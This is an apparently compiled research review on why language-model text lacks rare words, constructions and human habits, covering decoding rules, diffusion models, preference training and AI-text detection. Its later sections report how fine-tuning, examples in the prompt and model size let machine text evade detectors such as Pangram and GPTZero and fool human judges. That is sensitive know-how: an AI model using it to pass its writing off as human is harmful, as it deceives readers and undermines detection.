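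Many models may no longer need a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens, at least for getting answers right. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open models on maths and multiple-choice questions. Six lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because they rambled until they ran out of space or never stated an answer. Discarding unlikely tokens recovered most of that loss. Among the models that stayed accurate, no truncation rule did better than plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. The test used only 50 questions of each type and did not measure prose quality.

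*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes top-p as the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but users of the big commercial chat systems often can't check which sampling rule is used or choose another. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting a user sends. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

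### Rare words in diffusion models

Some models lose rare words even without a cut-off. A diffusion language model starts from random noise at every position and refines all the positions together over many steps. In a continuous diffusion model, each position holds an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or part of one, and the software turns embeddings into words only at the final step.

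In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) generated 1,000 texts with each of three sizes of ELF, a continuous diffusion model. They compared the words with those in about 1,000 human documents from OpenWebText, the web corpus ELF's developers trained it on. The table shows the share of words in each set of texts that falls into each frequency band.

| How often the word occurs in English, per million words | ELF, 105M parameters | ELF, 342M | ELF, 652M | Human text | 652M model relative to human |
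|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 20.60% | 20.62% | 21.02% | 20.38% | 1.03× |
| 100 to 10,000 | 53.07% | 51.59% | 48.13% | 46.20% | 1.04× |
| 10 to 100 | 20.81% | 20.69% | 22.64% | 21.27% | 1.06× |
| 1 to 10 | 3.14% | 4.93% | 5.82% | 8.12% | 0.72× |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.44% | 0.68% | 0.80% | 2.51% | 0.32× |
| Below 0.1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.86% | 0.30× |
| Not in the dictionary | 1.67% | 1.25% | 1.35% | 0.66% | 2.05× |

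The largest model uses common words at almost exactly the human rate. Words that occur fewer than 10 times per million make up 11.5% of the human text, but only 3.9% of the smallest model's text and 6.9% of the largest's. Larger models therefore used more moderately rare words, but the share of the very rarest stayed at about 0.25%. Model size may not explain all of the difference, because Yang and Pan ran the smallest model with 32 refinement steps and the other two with 64.

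Some of the missing probability went to invented words, which appear twice as often in generated text as in human text. One summary by an ELF model began "New Barcelona president Neyll has resigned", but "Neyll" is in neither the source article nor the dictionary.

Missing data can't explain ELF's deficit of rare words, because the human documents used for comparison were part of its training data. Too little training is also an unlikely cause. The smallest ELF model was trained on five times as many tokens as a GPT-2 model of similar size, and Yang and Pan could raise GPT-2's share of rare words from zero to above the human level just by changing its decoding rule.

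| GPT-2 decoding rule | Words rarer than 10 per million | Relative to human | Not in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 0.00% | 0.00× | 0.00% |
| Top-k, 50 tokens | 5.56% | 0.48× | 0.24% |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 10.06% | 0.88× | 1.17% |
| Plain sampling | 14.60% | 1.27× | 3.01% |
| *Human text* | *11.49%* | *1.00×* | *0.66%* |

ELF's share of rare words varied much less, from about 0.33 to 0.65 times the human level across all the settings and model sizes that Yang and Pan compared. They trace the difference to how ELF refines its embeddings. Its developers trained the refining part to minimise squared error, and the best guess under squared error is an average of the possible answers. If a position could hold either a rare surname or a common one, the average is usually close enough to the common one that the software outputs the common one. By the last step, nearly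 every position has only one likely word left, so raising the temperature to 2.0 at that point increased the share of rare words only from 4.70% to 4.83%.

Several experiments support this explanation. When Yang and Pan fed clean embeddings of human text to the final part, which turns embeddings into words, it recovered all but one of 124,212 tokens, so the loss must happen earlier. They also added noise to human documents and checked which of 4,036 rare words survived one pass through the refining part. Only 7% of the rare words disappeared where the strongest competing word had very little probability, compared with 92% where it had the most.

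They then partly corrected the fault without retraining the model. Their method, GRAFT, stops partway through generation, finds rare words that have substantial probability but are less probable than another word, and restarts with up to 32 of them fixed. This raised the smallest model's share of rare words from 0.42 to 0.82 times the human level. The same procedure raised it only to 0.45 when it fixed the model's top choices instead. The model had evidently learned many of the rare words missing from its usual output.

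Diffusion models don't always lose rare words. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, works directly with tokens throughout. When it filled in positions in random order and sampled each token, rare words made up 11.2% of its output, close to the 11.5% in human text.

### Rare constructions in news writing

The evidence on grammar is less clear. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with texts that six open models generated from each article's headline and first three words. All six models were released before October 2023. The researchers analysed every text with the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar written by linguists that distinguishes about 300 types of construction. The table gives counts for some of these types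 in samples of 25,000 sentences.

| Construction | Example | Newspaper | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined nouns without an article | "author and commentator" | 311 | 117 |
| Compound participle | "right-handed" | 125 | 65 |
| Participial clause | "having tried that" | 1,736 | 1,116 |
| Sentence opening with a conjunction | "But the observation suits him." | 939 | 2,076 |
| Question | "How do you stay safe?" | 268 | 428 |
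| Inverted opening | "Below are some of the facts" | 5 | 15 |

The journalists used the different constructions more evenly than any of the models did, and used more of the unusual, stylistically marked ones. But five rare types occurred at most once in the newspaper sample and more than ten times in model samples of similar size. They include the one-word fragment "But!", a modifier in brackets as in "Some person (tall) was running away", and pairs of mass nouns such as "sand and gravel". People use all of these elsewhere, so their rarity in the newspaper may be due to chance or house style. A detector that treated every rare construction as a sign of human writing would wrongly count these five as evidence of a human author.

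The vocabulary results were also mixed. Each model left out more than 5,000 dictionary entries that the newspaper used, but used about 2,000 to 2,700 that the newspaper didn't. When Zamaraeva and colleagues pooled the text from all six models and drew a sample of the same size, the sample had a more varied vocabulary than the journalists' writing. Five of the six models also spread their words more evenly over grammatical classes than the journalists did. None of the differences for the common constructions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

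The twelve journalists with more than 100 sentences each in the data differed more in grammar from one another than from a model, which is the most awkward result for detection. The models hardly differed among themselves, and a check with equal sample sizes gave similar results.

A model that writes like an average of many people can be closer to each of them than they are to each other. Suppose one journalist at a newspaper uses participial clauses in 2% of sentences and another uses them in 10%. A model that uses them in 6% is four percentage points from each journalist, while the journalists are eight points apart. A rate below the newspaper's average may therefore be normal for a particular writer. A lack of variation across a large group of texts could be more informative, because it would be unusual for twelve supposed authors to all write close to the average.

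### Which shortfalls come from the data

GPT-2 used more rare words than people did when its text was generated with plain sampling, so its shortage of rare words under top-k and top-p sampling comes from the decoding rule, not a gap in the training data. This result covers rare words as a group, and GPT-2 may still lack particular words that seldom appeared in its training text.

ELF loses words because it learned to average over candidates and doesn't pick any word until the end of generation. The missing words were in its training text, and GRAFT brought many of them back without new data, so a gap in the data isn't the cause here either.

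Zamaraeva and colleagues compared finished newspaper texts without varying the training data or the decoding rule, so their comparison can't show what caused the differences. The mix of sources in the training data, the decoding rule and the bare headline prompt could all have contributed. In chat assistants, training on human ratings can also narrow the range of wording before decoding begins. A shortage of rare constructions in the data wouldn't alone explain why the models used some of them more than the journalists did.

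Training data and decoding can also remove a word together. In the example of the form, suppose editors had removed two thirds of the uses of "later" from the training text. The model would then give "later" a probability of 4.3% instead of 12%, just behind "tonight" at 5.4%. Top-p at 0.9 would keep "tomorrow", "today" and "tonight", and "later" would never appear. Restoring the deleted examples or raising *p* to 0.95 would make it possible again.

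## Human manners removed when a model is trained as an assistant

A chat assistant can lack a habit that its base model learned from many examples. Suppose a base model swears in 2% of office messages, as often as people do. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good reply. The model still learns by predicting the next token, so if none of the replies contains a swearword, an ideal learner would stop swearing when it writes as an assistant.

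Preference training can remove human manners that remain after training on demonstrations. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. This can remove swearing even if raters choose the clean answer only a little more often.

Neither step removes the model's ability to swear. An assistant can usually still write dialogue for a foul-mouthed character if asked, but it rarely swears unprompted. AI-written replies on social media often lack hostility, which may disappear in the same way.

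*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about 50% fewer pronouns in essays written with language models than in essays people wrote themselves, which it interprets as a loss of argument from personal experience. People revising a draft typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%, whereas three language models revising human drafts cut pronouns by 40–60%, and by 31–56% even when asked for minimal edits. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible. A shortage of "I" and "we" in the pretraining data seems an unlikely cause, because the web contains so much personal writing.

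### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the narrowing to what they call typicality bias, a preference among raters for conventional answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters do the same, they will more often choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

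Its effect follows from the usual goal of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. A number β sets how heavily training penalises moving away. For each possible answer, the best solution is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Now let the reward be the answer's true quality plus α × log(old probability), where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Since exp(α × log *p* / β) is the same as *p* to the power α/β, the solution becomes:

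new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels out, leaving each answer's old probability raised to a power above one. Estimating the raters' preferences more accurately would not help, because the bias is part of those preferences.

When α equals β, the power is 2. If three equally good replies have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares of those probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their total, 0.46, gives the third column of the table. The last column shows the result if the first reply comes in six equally likely wordings, each with a probability of 0.1.

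| Reply | Base model | Power 2, one wording each | Power 2, six wordings of the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll send the form tomorrow." | 60% | 78.3% | 37.5% |
| "You'll have the form tomorrow." | 30% | 19.6% | 56.3% |
| "Form's coming tomorrow, promise." | 10% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

If each reply has only one wording, the probability of the rarest reply falls from 10% to about 2%. This is the same arithmetic as decoding at a temperature of 0.5, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. Raising the temperature doesn't exactly reverse the effect, because it changes each token's odds separately.

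The last column shows that a reply with one fixed wording can overtake a more common reply that people phrase in many ways. Typicality bias could therefore encourage stock phrases. It can't explain the loss of a habit whose fixed wording is already the base model's most probable reply, because raising the probabilities to a power above one makes that reply even more probable. For such a habit to disappear, raters must mark it down or the demonstrations must leave it out.

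Zhang and colleagues tested raters for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same request and measured each answer's probability under two large base models. Raters found the more probable answers more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one model and 0.65 for the other.

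This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but even when two answers were equally correct, the more typical one may also have been clearer, in which case raters were right to prefer it. The estimate uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly into 1 + α/β. The power of 2 in the example is only an illustration.

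Models trained as assistants can still give unusual answers to some extent. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about a coffee that "got mugged", but it gave five different jokes when asked once for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, prompts of this kind made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of generation can't solve the problem alone, but they mainly tested switching off the model's written reasoning, and changing the prompt evidently helps more.

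### Is typicality bias the main cause?

If it were, text should become more predictable mainly during preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the study used the other family's base model to measure how predictable they were. The table converts the results to perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

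| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| After demonstrations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| After preference training | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.9 | no such stage |

Almost all of the drop happened during training on demonstrations, and preference training reversed a little of it. Preference training still changed the style. Relative to its base model, each family's final model assigned higher probability to the stories written after that step than to those written before it. An outside model's perplexity score does not capture this kind of house style.

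Typicality bias might still have an indirect effect, though neither study tests this. Much of the demonstration data for Olmo 3, a later model in the same series, came from older assistants, so a bias in the ratings used to train those assistants could have reached Olmo 3 through their answers.

AI judges now also choose some of the preferred answers, as they did for Olmo 3. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes models favour predictable stories when they act as judges. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, post-training didn't raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the test couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The models were small, but the result gives little reason to expect AI judges to add much typicality bias.

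Karouzos and colleagues found that answers from Olmo 3's final models varied less in meaning than the base model's, but not in wording. This is another mismatch with the theory, because raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power above one should produce near-duplicates, with less variety in both. Sixteen answers to the same prompt contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings when they came from the base model and 1.8 when they came from the final models. For stories, one version's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise may have occurred because the base model repeated itself at the low temperature used, 0.6.

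Typicality bias probably contributes to the narrowing, but demonstrations look at least as important in the open models that researchers have followed. The loss of varied meaning, like the lack of variation among model-written news texts, would show mainly across a group of texts, such as thirty essays on one question.

### Comparing human, base and assistant text

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared how the original author, a base model and its instruction-tuned version continued the same human-written openings. They took 100 openings each from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. To keep length from affecting the results, they discarded any machine continuation more than 20% longer or shorter than the human one.

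They first measured how much each continuation overlapped with a corpus of about 600 billion tokens of text from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the corpus, then averaged the lengths. A four-word text that occurs in full in the corpus scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.5. If only its first two words and its last two words occur there as pairs, it scores (2 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5.

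In all five kinds of writing, human text overlapped most with the corpus, base-model text less and instruction-tuned text least. The gap between human and base-model text is hard to interpret because the corpus includes some of the collections that the human texts came from. Merrill and colleagues, whose human text was newer than their corpus, found more overlap in base-model text than in human text. The difference between base and instruction-tuned text is more informative because neither is in the corpus, although a base model may sometimes reproduce the article whose opening it is given.

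AI detectors separated the two kinds of machine text far more sharply. Xu, Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar test with the two versions of Llama-3-8B in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026). They gave the models the first sentence of each of 256 human passages and scored only what the models wrote next.

| Measurement | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
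| Flagged as AI by Pangram (Anand and colleagues) | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| Flagged as AI by GPTZero (Anand and colleagues) | 2.9% | 84.5% |
| Average probability of a human author, Pangram (Xu and colleagues) | 98.8% | 17.1% |
| Average probability of a human author, GPTZero (Xu and colleagues) | 96.7% | 30.3% |

Some of the gap in Anand and colleagues' test comes from the prompts. The base models continued a text, while the instruction-tuned models were asked to write, for example, a news article with a given opening. When both received the same plain-text prompt, detection rates for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were still 51, 31 and 90 percentage points higher than for their base models. Post-training therefore has a large effect on detection, but this comparison can't separate the effects of demonstrations and preference training.

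Fluent writing doesn't explain why the base models escaped detection. In a smaller comparison by Anand and colleagues, a Claude model judged the instruction-tuned continuation more fluent than the base model's about 94% of the time.

Studies of style also find that base models write more like people than assistant-trained models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human English best overall. GPT-3.5, used for plain text completion, did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0, so a poor choice of temperature can cancel the advantage.

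Training a model as an assistant may even turn a shortage of participial clauses, such as "having tried that", into an excess. The older open models that Zamaraeva and colleagues tested used these clauses about a third less than newspaper journalists. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises another study, in which instruction-tuned models used present-participle clauses two to five times as often as people. The studies covered different genres and counted slightly different constructions, so post-training may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a detector that relied on a shortage of these clauses could mistake an assistant's text for a person's.

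### A detector that does catch base models

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, got a very different result with a detector called DivEye. It uses GPT-2 to calculate each token's surprisal, −log *p*, which is high for unexpected words. It then computes nine numbers that summarise how surprisal varies across the text. Four describe the overall distribution, including its average and spread. The other five describe how surprisal changes from one token to the next and how irregular those changes are. A small classifier learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of people and of machines.

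One test of DivEye used texts from eight versions of OLMo-3-7B, covering various subject areas and decoding settings. A single detector was trained on three quarters of the texts from all eight versions, together with human texts, and tested on the rest. It was 97.33% accurate for the base model and 100% accurate for the versions trained on answer pairs or to reason before answering. If the test contained 150 texts from each version, the difference is four texts.

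Pangram misses about 91% of base-model texts while DivEye catches nearly all of them, most likely because DivEye was trained on text from the same base model, labelled as machine-generated. The developers of Pangram and GPTZero have probably concentrated on text from assistants, because most people use those. Decoding settings may also have contributed. Basani and Chen's mix of settings could include low temperatures, at which base models often produce repetitive text, whereas Anand and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and filtered out badly broken base-model text.

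If base-model text had exactly the same distribution as human text, no detector, however trained, could do better than guessing. The OLMo-3 result is therefore evidence of a difference, although the classifier might have used differences in subject or length if the human texts weren't well matched. The commercial detectors mostly pick up the style of an assistant. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that these detectors track the effects of instruction tuning more than any fixed property of machine text.

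DivEye isn't ready to replace them. On a benchmark with many subjects and models, it wrongly flagged about 26% of human texts, which is too many for use in a school. The OLMo-3 test also doesn't show that DivEye would catch text from a base model it wasn't trained on. Researchers could test this by training a detector on text from several families of base models, setting its threshold to flag no more than 1% of human texts, and running it on another family's continuations of human openings.

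For now, a pass from Pangram or GPTZero is weak evidence that a base model didn't write a text. Anand and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also deliberately lowered the detection rates of machine text. A change of style, for instance from further training on one author's work, could lower them unintentionally.

### Words that assistants use too often

Post-training also adds habits. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The table shows some of the words whose use increased most.

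| Word | Base, per million words | Instruction-tuned, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84× |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49× |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33× |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29× |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27× |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17× |

A rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two uses in the base model's output, so the exact multiples for "nuanced" and "radar" are unreliable. "Radar" is also misleading because several of the abstracts were about radar, and the instruction-tuned model used the word when continuing them while the base model didn't. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The instruction-tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves.

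Juzek and Ward then tested whether human feedback could be responsible for the overused words. They recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each person saw pairs of abstracts written by the same model and closely matched in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few, and chose one from each pair. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of these words.

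The evidence for this preference is weaker than its reported statistical significance suggests. The simple test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so an even split is just inside the range. The significance level reported for this analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, which would be an even split.

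But even a slight preference could have a large effect. In the standard model of such choices, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476) ≈ 0.096. By the formula for preference training, this multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of abstract over the other by exp(0.096/β), which is about 2.6 if β is 0.1 and about 25 if β is 0.03. Real training may stop well short of this, and the abstracts differed in many words at once, so the figures show only that a small bias can grow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly concludes that standard feedback training magnifies small quirks in the preference data.

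Typicality bias is a poor explanation for these words. "Nuanced" was very rare in the base model's abstracts, so a preference for typical wording should, if anything, have made it rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may instead treat such words as signs of quality when they skim an unfamiliar text. The demonstrations might also have contained too many of these words. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse, but neither this comparison nor their earlier one with Llama 2 can rule it out. Human feedback is a plausible cause of overused words, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the overuse it explains.

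"Nuanced" was also an exception in the experiment. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, but participants may have recognised the word as typical of AI and preferred the other abstract for that reason. If raters for new models do the same, training could make those models use "nuanced" less often than people do, and the word would begin to suggest a human author rather than a machine.

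## Whether larger models and targeted data make text pass as human

If post-training can remove a human habit, later changes might bring it back. A developer could switch to a larger model, put examples of human writing in the prompt, or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning here means further training on targeted data, which are examples chosen to supply a behaviour the model lacks. Extra parameters help a model learn rare patterns, but they don't make an assistant swear in office messages if it has learned not to. Examples in a prompt show the model someone's habits without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning can undo part of post-training because it changes those parameters.

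The number of examples matters most for rare habits. If someone swears in 2% of their messages, a sample of ten has an 82% chance of containing no swearing, while a sample of 2,000 would include about 40 messages with swearing.

### Imitating people on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, had 70 billion. For each set of replies, the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of machine replies and human messages, then measured its accuracy on messages it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%.

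The researchers tried five configurations, each adding to the one before. The simplest prompt contained only the post and a request for a reply. The second added a persona, a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies. The third added ten of those replies, and the fourth added related posts by the same user. For the fifth, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on their full training set.

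With the persona prompt, which is the usual method in social simulations, the classifier's accuracy never fell below 85%. The persona made no difference or slightly raised accuracy. The ten replies lowered it by about 2–6 percentage points and the related posts by another 2–10. Fine-tuning made several instruction-tuned models harder to detect but some base models much easier. Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a separate classifier rated most human, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5–10 points. After all this, the classifier still identified machine text with 70–80% accuracy.

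Examples may have helped more reliably than a persona because they show spelling, length and punctuation directly, while a description such as "sarcastic" doesn't show how that person writes sarcasm. Base models had no assistant style for fine-tuning to remove, which could explain why they gained less from it. But the researchers tested fine-tuning only in combination with examples and related posts, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have achieved alone.

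The test may exaggerate some differences. The human messages came from the training set and weren't replies to the same posts, so the classifier could have picked up differences in subject. Reply length also helped the classifier on Bluesky and Reddit, but the models were told to write one sentence and the people were not.

### Why hostility and emotion remained

Pagan and colleagues trained another classifier on countable features to see which differences distinguished the models' text from people's. An automatic rater scored each message for toxicity, and this score was among the most useful features for nearly every model. With the best configurations, hashtags and emojis became less useful on X, toxicity became more useful on X and Reddit, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Words for positive emotion still separated some models from people on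 X and Bluesky, as did words for negative emotion on Reddit.

These importance scores are relative, so toxicity may have risen in the ranking partly because other differences had shrunk. They also don't show whether the models were too hostile or not hostile enough. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found that GPT-4o used slightly less offensive language in tweets than people did. The gap almost disappeared after they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 tweets.

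Post-training probably discourages hostility, but it can't be the whole explanation, because toxicity also helped to identify base models. Missing context is another likely reason, since someone who snaps at a stranger on Reddit may be reacting to an argument further up the thread that the models didn't see. Ten sample replies may also include few angry ones, and choosing the best of 20 candidates can't add anger if all 20 are polite.

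### Is there a trade-off with meaning?

The configurations that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. Pagan and colleagues measured this similarity with a score that is 1 for texts the measuring model treats as identical. The median score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When they chose the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, the score on X rose to 0.32, but the replies were often no harder to detect than unselected ones. They conclude that sounding human and saying what the person would have said are competing goals.

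The evidence that the two goals compete is weaker than that. The most human-looking candidate was also the closest in meaning about 5–10% of the time, and choosing at random from 20 candidates would give 5%. If the goals worked against each other, the choices should have coincided less often than chance, so the goals look mostly unrelated. The study also doesn't report how similar two people's replies to the same post would be. A score of 0.16 may be normal for a second person with a different opinion.

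### Does size help?

Pagan and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't write more like people, because Llama 3.1 70B did no better than the smaller models. But this conclusion rests on one large model. Because it was a base model, the only close comparison is with the 8-billion-parameter base model from the same family.

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) is a broader comparison, in which sixteen open instruction-tuned models wrote social media posts in ten languages for particular platforms and audiences. The table shows model sizes in billions of parameters (B) and the average share of English posts that three detectors caught.

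| Model family | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 72% (2B), 61% (9B), 89% (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 62% (4B), 37% (27B) |
| Qwen3 | 88% (1.7B), 75% (4B), 47% (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 86% (1B), 93% (3B), 94% (8B), 88% and 93% (two 70B models) |

In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, the detectors caught far fewer posts by the largest model than by the smallest. Llama models showed no such trend. The largest Gemma 2 model did not follow its family's trend, possibly because it wrote very long posts, averaging over 400 words across all languages. Length might also explain part of the Gemma 3 result, since the smaller model wrote longer posts, but the Qwen3 models' posts differed little in length.

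Each figure comes from 108 posts, enough to make the large gaps convincing. A larger model can help text pass as human, but not in every model family. Macko had no comparable human posts, so the results don't show how often the detectors would have wrongly flagged human writing.

For the largest commercial models the evidence is less direct. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors needed retraining for some new models but then identified nearly all of those models' rewrites, which suggests that the signs of machine generation have mostly changed in newer models rather than disappeared.

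### Fine-tuning on tweets and on single authors

Dawkins and colleagues tested model size and fine-tuning together. Four instruction-tuned models wrote tweets on eleven controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion, from a short description of the topic and the opinion to express. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 and repeated the task. They trained a separate classifier on each model's output, and the table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

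| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 800 tweets | After 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

The larger models were clearly harder to detect than the smaller ones, but only after fine-tuning. This may be because they already encoded more about how people write, and a little fine-tuning was enough to bring it out. The first 800 tweets used for fine-tuning had much more effect than the next 1,200.

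Fine-tuning mostly removed GPT-4o's excesses. Before fine-tuning, a random GPT-4o tweet nearly always contained more emojis than a random human one, and it was usually longer. Both differences almost vanished afterwards. The model also went from using too many hashtags to using too few, so fine-tuning can also create a shortfall.

People found the fine-tuned tweets harder to identify too. In tests with 250 paid online participants, accuracy was 61.2% for tweets from the original GPT-4o and 53.9% for tweets from the version trained on 2,000 examples.

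Fine-tuning has had its largest effect on detection in literary prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked models and trained writers for passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were prompted with 20 excerpts by the author, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 97% and 91% of their passages, respectively. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram flagged 3% of these models' passages and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

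The 3% is one flagged passage out of 30, one from each fine-tuned model. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, still far below 97%. The amount of training text ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, and had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report whether it was related to detection, but with only one passage flagged, it can't have made much difference within this range.

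Here too, fine-tuning seems to have removed an excess. With prompting alone, clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection by readers with training in creative writing. After fine-tuning, they explained about 1%, which is not reliably different from zero. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a closely related paper, reports that expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when models worked from a prompt, but the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. Judges can prefer a passage without believing that a person wrote it, though many of the writers said afterwards that they no longer felt able to tell.

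### Why the results seem to disagree

A detection accuracy of 70–80% and a detection rate of 3% look contradictory, but they come from very different detectors.

| Study | Machine text | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | Short replies, best methods | Trained on the same model's replies | 70–80% accuracy |
| Dawkins and colleagues | Tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o | Trained on the same model's tweets | 71.6% accuracy |
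| Dawkins and colleagues | Tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o | GPTZero as sold | 49.4% accuracy |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary passages by fine-tuned GPT-4o | Pangram as sold | 3% of machine passages flagged |

The two social media studies agree closely on detectors trained on text from the model they are meant to detect. Other detectors miss most fine-tuned text, which, like text from base models, lacks much of the assistant style that commercial detectors look for. A classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on tweets from the original GPT-4o was 99.6% accurate on that model's tweets and 50.5% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version.

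The task probably matters less than the choice of model. Longer texts are usually easier to classify, so the length of the literary passages should have helped Pangram. GPT-4o was probably much larger than most of the models Pagan and colleagues used, and it started with a strong assistant style that fine-tuning could remove.

Nobody in these studies trained a detector on the literary passages. A detector trained on output from models fine-tuned on several authors, then tested on other authors, would probably do better than Pangram's 3%. The size of the improvement is hard to guess because detectors of this kind transfer poorly. The best classifier for GPT-4o's fine-tuned tweets needed examples from that exact model, and someone running a private model has no reason to share them.

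### How well people can tell

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 of these tests with students and paid online participants. Judges held both conversations at once for up to five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang, and picked Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time when it had the same instructions.

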